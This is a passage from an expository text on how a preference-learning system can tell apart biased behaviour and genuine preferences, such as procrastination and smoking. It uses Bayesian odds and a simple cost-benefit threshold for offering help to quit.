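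Infante and colleagues' doubts apply more to some people than to others. They allow that a model with two competing systems, one farsighted and one impulsive, may be reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. His repeated attempts are evidence of what he wants, but Joe has given the manager no comparable evidence.

### Explaining away a bad habit

A learner that too readily attributes behavior to good reasons has the opposite problem, because it can find a good reason for almost anything. Heidhues and Strack show how easy this is when the effort a task takes can vary from day to day in any way. Suppose the task takes either no effort or one unit, and set the chance that it takes none on a given day equal to the share of people who finish that day. This model fits any pattern of delay, however impatient people actually are. A learner that considers such explanations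 could therefore treat all procrastination as sensible.

Bayes' rule offers some protection against explanations that fit any behavior, because they don't make any particular behavior very likely. Suppose one explanation is an unknown reason that makes delay and action equally likely each day, and the other is a bias that makes delay 90% likely. Ten days of delay multiply the odds in favor of the bias by (0.9/0.5)^10, or about 357. This protection disappears if the designer adjusts the unknown reason to fit the data after seeing them. An innocent explanation should therefore make a prediction that could fail, like the one about what the driver does when the salt truck doesn't come.

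This doesn't help with the smoker, because a simple liking for cigarettes predicts daily smoking as well as any bias does. His comments about quitting and any steps he takes to make smoking harder are better evidence. But he might defend the habit either because he enjoys it or because quitting has been too hard, so a single endorsement shouldn't settle the matter.

A preference learner can keep the innocent explanation open and still act. Suppose that an offer of help with quitting is worth $50 on average to a smoker who wants to quit, and costs a contented smoker $1 in annoyance. By the same formula as before, the offer is worthwhile if there is more than a 1/51 chance, or about 2%, that the smoker wants to quit. Taking away his cigarettes would require much stronger evidence, because a contented smoker would lose far more than a dollar.
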